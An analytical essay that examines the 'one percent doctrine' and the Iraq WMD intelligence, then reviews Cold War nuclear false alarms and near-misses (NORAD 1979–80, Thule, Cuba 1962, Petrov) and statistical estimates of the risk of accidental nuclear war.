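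Defenders of the doctrine could reply that the United States can do more about a terrorist cell than about the world's emissions. That may be true, but the argument depends on how much a response would achieve for its cost, which the doctrine leaves out. In his book, Sunstein defends the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gases, largely by comparing its costs and benefits for Americans. Waldron objects that Sunstein says too little about the people abroad whom American emissions harm. A similar objection applies to a war Americans start for their own safety, if most of the dead are foreigners.

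Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how terrible an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. He also thinks that the vividness of September 11 raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism, while climate change had produced no comparable event. People can also make the opposite mistake. Phillips-Robins notes that psychologists have found a tendency to ignore small probabilities and events that people have never experienced. So whether people treat a 1 percent chance as a certainty or as zero may depend on whether they remember a similar event.

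### When nobody knows the odds

The best defense of acting on the worst case is that sometimes nobody can estimate its probability. Sunstein rejects the one percent doctrine, but according to a City Journal review, he accepts that guarding against the worst case can make sense when the odds are unknowable, provided the response does not risk something even worse. The review argues that leaders often need guidance most in such cases. Terrorists had never set off a nuclear bomb, so in 2001 leaders had no record from which to calculate the odds.

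Decision theorists call one version of this approach maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule ignores probabilities, which seems reasonable if nobody knows them and one of the outcomes is ruin.

Phillips-Robins thinks it is nearly always a mistake to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of harming millions of people in a way the trials missed. Maximin would have regulators reject the drug. For a threat like a pandemic, maximin gives no guidance, since every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome. He also mentions two legal scholars who think that when the odds are truly unknown, it is just as rational to choose the option with the best possible outcome. If they are right, not knowing the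 odds is no particular reason for caution.

The defense seems to work when the worst result of responding is clearly much milder than the worst result of doing nothing. Tenet's trip to Pakistan passes that test. Closing the borders to stop a ship from smuggling in a bomb may not. Sunstein thinks the closure could itself cause thousands of deaths by increasing global poverty. The invasion of Iraq was a poor candidate for this defense because its worst possible results included the attack it was supposed to prevent.

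This argument is also an odd defense of Cheney, because his rule depends on a threshold of 1 percent. If nobody can estimate the odds, nobody can know that they have reached it.

### Iraq

Suskind presents the doctrine as a general guide to American policy, and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the obvious test of that claim. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They did not think it had a nuclear weapon or would have one until 2007 or 2009, as Tenet confirmed in an interview with Michigan Public (2007).

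Much of the argument over the nuclear program concerned aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium, but according to a 2003 statement by Tenet of the CIA, they disagreed about what Iraq intended. The CIA and two military agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge experts, thought ordinary military uses were more plausible. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded either, and a Carnegie Endowment table lists some of its reasons, including how many tubes Iraq wanted and how little Iraq did to hide the purchases. The bureau called the tubes central to the nuclear case, while Tenet later described them as only one of six elements.

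Officials went further in public than the estimate did. Cheney said that Saddam had "in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons". Bush said that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Tenet (2004) insisted in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the analysts had never called the threat imminent.

After the invasion, Iraq turned out to have no such weapons and had apparently not worked on them for a long time. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. The agencies had believed what they told the president and "were simply wrong". The commission still faulted them for relying on assumptions more than data, for accepting weak evidence as hard confirmation when they could have known how weak it was, and for not being more candid about what they did not know.

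By early 2008 Waldron could list the war's harms as tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, a civil war, and an expensive occupation with no end in sight. The war may also have made terrorism worse. In NBC News' *Interview of the Vice President by Tim Russert* (2006), Russert reminded Cheney that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had wondered in 2003, after the invasion, whether the United States was creating more terrorists than it was killing.

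The doctrine probably did not cause the war. The National Security Archive's *The Iraq War -- Part I* (2010) shows that in November 2001, the month of Cheney's remark, Rumsfeld was already discussing plans for Iraq with the general in charge. Common Dreams' *After Thousands Have Died, Tenet Comes Clean* (2007) quotes Tenet doubting that WMD were the principal cause. Waldron thinks the real purpose was to show what happens to regimes that defy the United States. But a review of Tenet's memoir in The New York Review of Books argues "no intelligence, no war". Both views could be right if officials wanted the war for other reasons but could not have won support for it without citing the weapons.

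Officials who sincerely feared Iraqi weapons did not need the doctrine to justify concern. Waldron supposes that few of them would have put the chance as low as 1 percent, and many might have said one in three or one in five. But those are the odds that Iraq had weapons or was developing them, which is very different from a nuclear attack on an American city.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill 500,000 people and that a war to prevent it would kill 100,000. Counting only deaths, the war is worthwhile if it removes at least a 20 percent chance of the attack. Suppose also that there is a one-in-three chance that Iraq has a nuclear program, an even chance that the program would produce a bomb, and an even chance that Iraq would then give the bomb to terrorists who use it. The chance of an attack is then about 8 percent, which is frightening but too low to justify the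 war. Someone who treats that 8 percent as a certainty would still think the war is right.

The doctrine may therefore have helped turn officials' serious worry into an invasion, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation. If a 1 percent chance had been enough, officials would not have needed to claim that they were nearly sure. There was also more than a 1 percent chance that Iran or North Korea was developing nuclear weapons, yet the United States invaded neither. Officials presumably thought about the consequences of a war with North Korea, and they could have thought as hard about the consequences of a war with Iraq.

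## False alarms and near-misses in Cold War command systems

During the Cold War, American officials thought a surprise missile attack was unlikely but planned for it anyway, the National Security Archive notes. This was reasonable, because a country that lost its bombers and missiles on the ground might have had little left to retaliate with. But most ways of protecting these forces from a surprise attack also made it easier to start a war by mistake.

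### How fear of surprise attack shaped the forces

In the 1950s and 1960s SAC, the bomber command, kept some of its nuclear-armed planes in the air around the clock, though they sometimes crashed with their bombs aboard. Later it kept its alert bombers on the ground. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told President Carter that this was possible because the warning system had improved enough to get the bombers away in time. The change ended the danger of constant flying, but it made the bombers rely on the warning computers and react to the computers' mistakes.

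Crews had to fuel the early ICBMs before launch, but the solid-fuel Minuteman could launch within minutes of an order. This speed made the missile harder to destroy on the ground but left less time to discover that the order was a mistake.

In the late 1970s, launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls "launch under attack", became an established option in American war plans. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, thought this weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Supporters of the option argued that the Soviet Union would gain nothing by attacking silos that might be empty when its warheads arrived. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that submarines can deter an attack without it. In 2015, the United States could have lost all 450 of its land-based missiles and still had about 1,050 warheads at sea.

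American submarines carried plenty of warheads in 1980 too, but they needed orders from leaders who had survived an attack. In June 1980 William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that it was doubtful the president and the secretary of defense would survive a Soviet strike on the command system. This danger was a better reason for haste than the weakness of the silos, but the government could also have addressed it by protecting its leaders better, as Odom recommended.

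The same fear led presidents to delegate authority in advance. In the late 1950s Eisenhower allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own authority if an attack left no time to reach him. A strike on Washington could then no longer prevent retaliation, but more people could start a nuclear war. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a deep bunker launch the country's missiles under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since they could count on retaliation even if they waited. But it also left the final decision to those few officers and a largely automatic system.

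### How a warning reached the president

By 1979 four American command posts handled missile warnings: NORAD's inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, SAC's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's own, and the Pentagon's reserve post in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the main radars watching for submarine missiles sent their data to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analyzed everything and passed on the results. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare what NORAD's computers sent them with data directly from some of the sensors.

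Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile fired from the Soviet Union, and radars in the far north could give about 15. Radars of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a missile fired from a submarine off the coast. Duty officers had to spend part of that time discussing the evidence, first among themselves and then, if the threat seemed possible, with more senior people in a threat assessment conference. In June 1978, *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) recorded a conference that ran from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m. over a radar computer's mistake. Seven minutes would be a quick response to Soviet ICBMs, but a missile from a submarine off the coast might have landed by then.

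The president was the last person in the warning chain. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's White House staff and later ran the CIA, estimated that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar reported that a submarine-launched missile was about to land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have put Carter on the line instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

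### The simulated attack of November 9, 1979

In March 1978, after President Carter visited the Pentagon's command post, Brzezinski (1978) reassured him about false alarms in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, writing that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD had put no confidence in any of them. Brzezinski still thought the command and warning system was "not in the best shape", and Carter agreed. The same year, the GAO, Congress's auditor, warned that NORAD's new computers were inadequate. They had so little capacity that the military had put off 49 requirements for the missile warning system. The Air Force accepted the computers anyway in September 1979, and the GAO later complained about the decision.

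According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software on November 9 with a simulated world war that was supposed to run on an offline backup system. The simulated attack somehow got into the live display and went out automatically to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion to say, as many accounts do, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive has published a March 1980 letter in which NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

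Brown told Carter that NORAD's display had shown more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. A later National Security Archive publication gives a total of 1,400. Both figures could be right if the rest were land-based.

NORAD sent up ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a plane from which the president could run a nuclear war, took off without him. Accounts conflict over what the nuclear forces did. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Brown's version deserves more weight, even though he had a motive to play the alarm down, because he was writing to the president within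 two weeks about something many officers could have contradicted.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally, and neither showed any missiles. By Brown's account a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment that there was no attack. (A headline from the National Security Archive has NORAD deciding after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to square with either account and may be a slip.)

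Brown admitted to real concern about the incident, but he concluded that the warning system was "fundamentally sound" and that it corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. He assured Carter that it could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. He had some grounds for confidence, since independent sensors had exposed the error quickly, but he ruled out a repeat before anyone knew how the failure had happened.

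In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) at the White House thought Brown added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president. Carter wrote on the memo that this was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard about it immediately. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Both notes are in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

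The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also complained, writing to Carter on November 14 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been informed. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. He may have been partly right, since the Soviet news agency soon took the same line, but Carter had also complained that nobody told him. The United States officially replied on December 4 that Brezhnev's message was inaccurate and unacceptable and that American forces were under reliable control.

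Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one because of a lack of money. Afterward it built a $16 million test center away from the mountain. Hartinger wrote in his March letter that stringent safeguards now prevented a repetition. That same evening, sensors detected four real missiles, which the Soviets had fired from a submarine area near Japan in a training exercise, and this set off another threat assessment conference. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The next computer failure came eleven weeks later, in a different part of the system.

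### The false missiles of May and June 1980

NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. The chip was in a device that prepared the messages after the main computers had analyzed the sensor data, so NORAD's own screens showed no attack while those at the other command posts showed incoming missiles.

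On May 28 SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began to investigate. The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out that a fault inserting only 2s does not explain the 9,000.

The site also reconstructed the much longer alarm of June 3 from a NORAD chronology, Brown's memos and Hart and Goldwater's report. The times below are in Washington time, and the sources differ by about a minute on when the alarm began.

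| Time (a.m.) | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 within seconds |
| 2:27 | SAC orders its alert crews to their planes to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews probably shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
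| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

If the alarm had been real, the submarine missiles would have landed long before the half-hour conference ended. But within minutes the officers had noticed that the sensors had detected no missiles, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and that different command posts had different figures. At one point the Pentagon's display showed that 220 ICBMs had already hit their targets, although officers in the building could tell that it had not been hit.

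It is less clear why the Pentagon called a more serious conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. Hart and Goldwater describe it as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* calls this account far too generous and offers no reasonable explanation for the step. Because the conference had met, the Pacific Command launched its flying command post, which stayed up for several hours. The president's flying command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. The New York Times reported that missile crews had also gone to a higher state of alert, which the Pentagon's summary does not mention.

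Carter asked what had triggered the warning and whether the two computer systems involved were connected. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the systems were connected, but that nobody yet knew the cause.

To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as before, hoping the error would recur. It had also installed a program meant to catch the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of June 6, and the program missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the reserve post's showed 2,020. SAC's crews again ran to their planes and started the engines. NORAD rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but a White House note written the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm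 stayed below that level.

The second scramble is harder to defend than the first, because SAC knew by then that the system was producing false messages. Its officers could fairly reply that an attack might still come on such a day and that the bombers can easily shut their engines off again. But Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction, an unnamed defense official would not rule it out, saying only that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones.

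### What Brown told Carter, and what changed

Brown was much more worried than he had been in November. His June 7 memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), calls the situation "very serious" and admits the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He still trusted people to prevent anything irreversible. He wanted the government to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

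Six days later Brown sent Carter suggested answers to questions, including that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. This may have been only a line for the public, but in the same memo he defended alerting the bombers on any warning at all. He treated a Soviet attack as something evidence could never quite rule out, while assuming that good procedures had made an irreversible American mistake impossible. By July he was more careful and warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. He also reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to this.

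Even the inquiries into the false alarms tended to return to the Soviet threat. Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion among the command posts on June 3 and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data. These concerns were sensible, but both were about underreacting. Neither document examines as closely how officers might have overreacted, for instance if the alarm had come during a crisis.

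After the false alarms of 1980, NORAD took the missile counts out of its line-checking message, added a display of what it was sending to others, and required its commander to release every outgoing warning. SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions, instead of alerting the bombers at once. The command posts also kept a voice line open to identify false displays quickly. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts, which suggests that some of these changes worked.

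Odom wanted to go further. He argued that the military could not be left to review the problem alone and proposed an outside commission under James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense. He also hoped the job would keep Schlesinger from criticizing the administration over the summer. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and leaders that could survive an attack, so that the president could respond when he chose, rather than within the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

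That summer Carter signed new directives on keeping the government running in a nuclear war and on how to use nuclear weapons. According to the Office of the Historian, the false alarms intensified the White House's existing worries about the command system. The option to launch under attack stayed in the war plans.

### The night Brzezinski's phone rang

The most famous story about these alarms is also the one whose date is hardest to establish. Gates wrote in his 1996 memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other system had picked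 up a launch.

The National Security Archive's first set of documents, published in 2012, dated the call to November 9, 1979. Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980, but gives the cause of the November alarm, a simulated attack in the live system. The documents seem to fit June better. On June 3, SAC's display showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, close to both of Gates's figures, and the alarm ended just before three in the morning. The Archive's later publication also reports that Odom listened to the June 3 conference and found it "eerie". Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, but someone retelling the story years later could easily have mixed up the two causes.

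If the call came in June, Brzezinski may have been preparing for a nuclear attack over a warning that the duty officers no longer believed. Odom normally joined at the threat assessment conference, which began at 2:49, and by then the command posts were convinced that the data were false. The account of the call rests on Brzezinski's recollection, as Gates retold it. Brzezinski's memo to Carter the next day discusses the alarm but doesn't mention the call.

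### Thule, 1960

In October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. NORAD quickly recognized the report as false. A secret 1975 history written for the Pentagon confirms these events. The more dramatic details, such as a computer rating the attack 99.9 percent certain and an officer asking where Khrushchev was (he was in New York), come from press accounts and later recollections.

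The radar had been in service for only a few days, and its designers had not prepared its computers for echoes from the moon. Engineers changed the system to reject them, but as with the chip in 1980, nobody could know how many other faults remained.

### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force spread its fighters over more airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all at once. It sent some, armed with nuclear weapons for use against Soviet bombers, to Volk Field in Wisconsin. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm at Volk Field was wired wrongly, so it sounded the signal for the fighters to take off. The pilots had heard there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. An officer reportedly drove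 onto the runway to stop them after staff at Duluth explained the mistake.

The political scientist Scott Sagan brought the incident to wide attention in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The details come partly from participants' memories. Commanders had expected the new airfields to make the fighters safer, and they probably did protect them against a Soviet attack. But the move also put nuclear weapons at a base with an alarm that nobody had properly tested. Because such episodes stayed almost unknown for thirty years, few people outside the Air Force could learn from them.

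Two days later American destroyers near Cuba found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. American records document the chase and the surfacing. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. They had sent Moscow an explanation of their signals and expected submarine captains to understand them, but the explanation apparently never reached the captains.

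Accounts of what happened inside the submarine rest on memory. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted parts of this story. Arkhipov himself said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low overhead and fired their guns, which the captain could have taken for an attack. The two versions differ too much for anyone to be confident about how close Savitsky came to firing. In both, he could have mistaken American signals or harassment for war while he had a nuclear weapon at hand. The two navies agreed on rules for such encounters in 1972, though not because of B-59, since Orlov's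 story became widely known only thirty years later.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On September 26, 1983, about six weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning center that night, decided it was a false alarm because, as he later explained, nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

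Soviet commanders had put the system on duty the year before, and Petrov later described it as unfinished. Engineers reportedly changed it afterward to prevent the same error. Nearly everything known about that night comes from interviews and memoirs from the 1990s or later, and the accounts differ. Kimball writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow, while in other accounts he phoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported the alert as a real attack, his commanders would have had only minutes to respond, but they could still have waited for the ground radars, which would have shown nothing.

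Petrov doubted the warning partly because the reported attack was too small to make sense. That reasoning would not have helped at NORAD in November 1979, when the display showed the kind of massive attack that American officers had trained to expect.

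## What the near-misses show about the chance of accidental nuclear war

None of these false alarms and near-misses led to a war, but researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and concludes that luck played little part, because the people in charge of the weapons had nearly always been careful.

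Lewis and colleagues agree with the other side that careful people prevented disaster. The two sides disagree mostly about whether anyone could have counted on those people to be careful.

### Luck or good safeguards

According to Lewis and colleagues, people often prevented disaster by breaking the rules. The rules required Petrov to pass on the warning in 1983, but he reported it as false without being sure. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut". He had a scientific background, and Lewis and colleagues doubt that a regular operator could have analyzed the data as he did. Someone else on duty might have passed the warning on as real. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that without people like Petrov and Arkhipov, there might already have been a global nuclear war.

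This looks doubtful, at least in Petrov's case. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the computer's alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. To act on it, the duty officer there would have had to set up a call among the country's political and military leaders. Podvig thinks they would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but launched nothing. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been none.

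Podvig describes other alarms that did not lead to a launch. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing off the system to a visiting party official, ran training data without telling his superiors. Every higher command center received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had started the launch procedure. In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a research rocket from Norway, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase. Podvig thinks he probably had not, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to him the day after the alarm.

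Podvig's account is better evidence for the safeguards than a general claim that people were careful, because it identifies the steps between a false alarm and a launch. But much of the protection came from the Soviet preference for waiting until warheads had exploded before launching. The United States kept launch on warning as an option. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has also explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are approaching, though Podvig suspects the basic procedures have not changed.

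In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on alert. The crews at all but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order. That is mostly reassuring, but one center obeyed, and crews who get used to ignoring orders are an imperfect safeguard.

Some skeptics, such as the foreign policy think tank Defense Priorities, argue that nuclear war is unlikely precisely because everyone expects it to be so terrible. This fear may explain why leaders hesitate, but it can't explain why equipment failures didn't do more harm. Arms Control Wonk (2019) describes a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 with two hydrogen bombs aboard, and neither deterrence nor diplomacy was the reason they didn't explode.

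Only four of the 13 incidents were false alarms, in which a warning system reported an attack that was not happening. This matters when using the incidents to judge the risk of accidental war, because several others, such as the standoffs between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001–02, were real conflicts that might have escalated.

### What a record without a war can prove

If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of avoiding one for 45 years, about the length of the Cold War, is (1 − p)⁴⁵.

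| Yearly risk | Chance of 45 years without a war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 3% | 25% |
| 6.4% | 5% |

Statisticians often reject a value if it would have made the observed record less than 5 percent likely. By that test, 45 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out a yearly risk above about 6.4 percent, but not any lower risk, including zero. At a risk of 1 percent a year, 45 years would usually pass without a war, but the chance of at least one war in a century would be 63 percent. Bringing the upper limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 years without a war.

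The record proves neither that the safeguards were good nor that the world was lucky. The calculation also assumes constant risk, which is clearly false, since October 1962 was much more dangerous than most months.

Another difficulty is that people can only study a history they have survived. If 1,000 copies of the world each had a 3 percent yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, about 250 would get through 45 years. Historians in those 250 would find no such war in their records, just as historians in much safer worlds would.

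Survivorship bias mainly limits what the record can show about the very worst nuclear disasters. Most nuclear wars would leave some survivors who would know what had happened, and if a single bomb had exploded by accident, plenty of people would have been around to investigate. The absence of these smaller disasters is therefore evidence of safety. Our own survival may be too, since safer worlds are more likely to survive, but philosophers disagree about this.

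### Counting near-misses

Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that near-misses contain information that a count of zero wars leaves out. He compares them to a coin that lands on its edge before falling, which matters even if the coin ends up on the safe side.

Counting the near-misses does not improve the estimate of the chance of war. If all 49 of Tertrais's episodes were equally dangerous, the fact that none led to nuclear war would, by the same test, rule out a chance of war above about 6 percent per episode. At 49 episodes in 72 years, that comes to at most 4 percent a year, the same limit we get from 72 years without a nuclear war. A longer list means more chances for disaster, but also more occasions when something prevented it. To learn more, we have to know how close each case came to war.

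What the near-misses show about the chance of accidental nuclear war depends largely on whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose two sensors each give a false warning in 1 percent of tests. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 tests. But if a shared cause makes both give false warnings once in 1,000 tests, joint errors will be about eleven times as common.

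*False Alarms, True Dangers?* points out that comparing satellite and radar data does not help if the fault lies outside both systems, as with the faulty chip in 1980. The comparison also fails if something looks like an attack to both, such as a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead. The safeguards still deserve some credit for 1980, because the chip did not corrupt the direct sensor data.

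The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not come during a crisis like that of 1962, which would have been a harder test of the warning system. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's explanation that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence might already have pointed to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could have been enough to produce high confidence that one was under way. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and was prepared to treat one as a sign of attack.

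The public record of near-misses is probably incomplete. Lewis and colleagues found no reported incidents in China, but they also found very little information. They note that the countries that release the most records can look the most accident-prone. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler report that NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. According to a reply to the online essay *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, Scott Sagan thought the cases he had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg" because the archival work was so difficult.

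Podvig is less worried about gaps in the record. He has almost no Soviet documents on accidents, but he thinks the memoirs and interviews give fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents are known. If he is right, the gaps matter less than they seem to, because finding another hundred minor false alarms would change the estimate far less than finding one more case in which a leader nearly ordered a launch.

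### Attempts to calculate the risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried to quantify the risk with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In their model, a false alarm leads to a U.S. launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, officers take it seriously enough to call a missile attack conference with the president, and the president decides to launch. The model assumes an equivalent procedure for Russia.

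Some of the model's inputs come from history. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year, and between 43 and 255 conferences at the next level down. The yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries is set at 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. In the model, a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

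The later steps have almost no history, so for them the model starts with every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely and then updates on the cases in which nothing happened. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1 in n + 2.

A simplified calculation for one country in quiet times shows how much this matters. Two conferences a year in three of seven years average 0.86 a year, or about 32 over the 37 years the model covers. If none went further, the formula gives a 1 in 34 chance that the next one will. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler knew of only one alarm that had reached a national leader, the Norwegian rocket in 1995, and no launch followed. With that one case, the formula gives a 1 in 3 chance that a leader would launch after an alarm reached them. Multiplying 0.86 by 1/34 and 1/3 gives a risk of about 0.8 percent a year.

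The 1 in 3 is what the formula produces when there is almost no evidence, so it is not really a finding about presidents. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never used his suitcase during the alarm, there may have been no case to count, and the formula would give even odds of a launch. Oddly, the formula also makes each alarm look more dangerous in a country that has had fewer false alarms, because that country has handled fewer of them safely.

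In the full model, the risk of a mistaken launch by either country averages about 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

Several of the assumptions probably make these figures too high. The model treats the Soviet system as equivalent to the American one, although Soviet leaders expected to wait for explosions before retaliating. The paper also acknowledges that its estimate of the chance of a crisis is probably too high. On the other hand, the fault tree leaves out many ways a war could start, and the paper recommends giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers.

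They check their estimate in two ways, but both checks are weak. The 37 years without a war rule out only risks above 8 percent a year. Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes is similar to theirs, but they used his figures for the chance of a crisis, so the two estimates aren't independent.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, cover more routes to war but do not estimate the probability. For its own forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites estimates from October 2022, during the war in Ukraine, that put the chance of imminent nuclear war between 1.6 and 17 percent. These estimates cover deliberate escalation as well as accidents.

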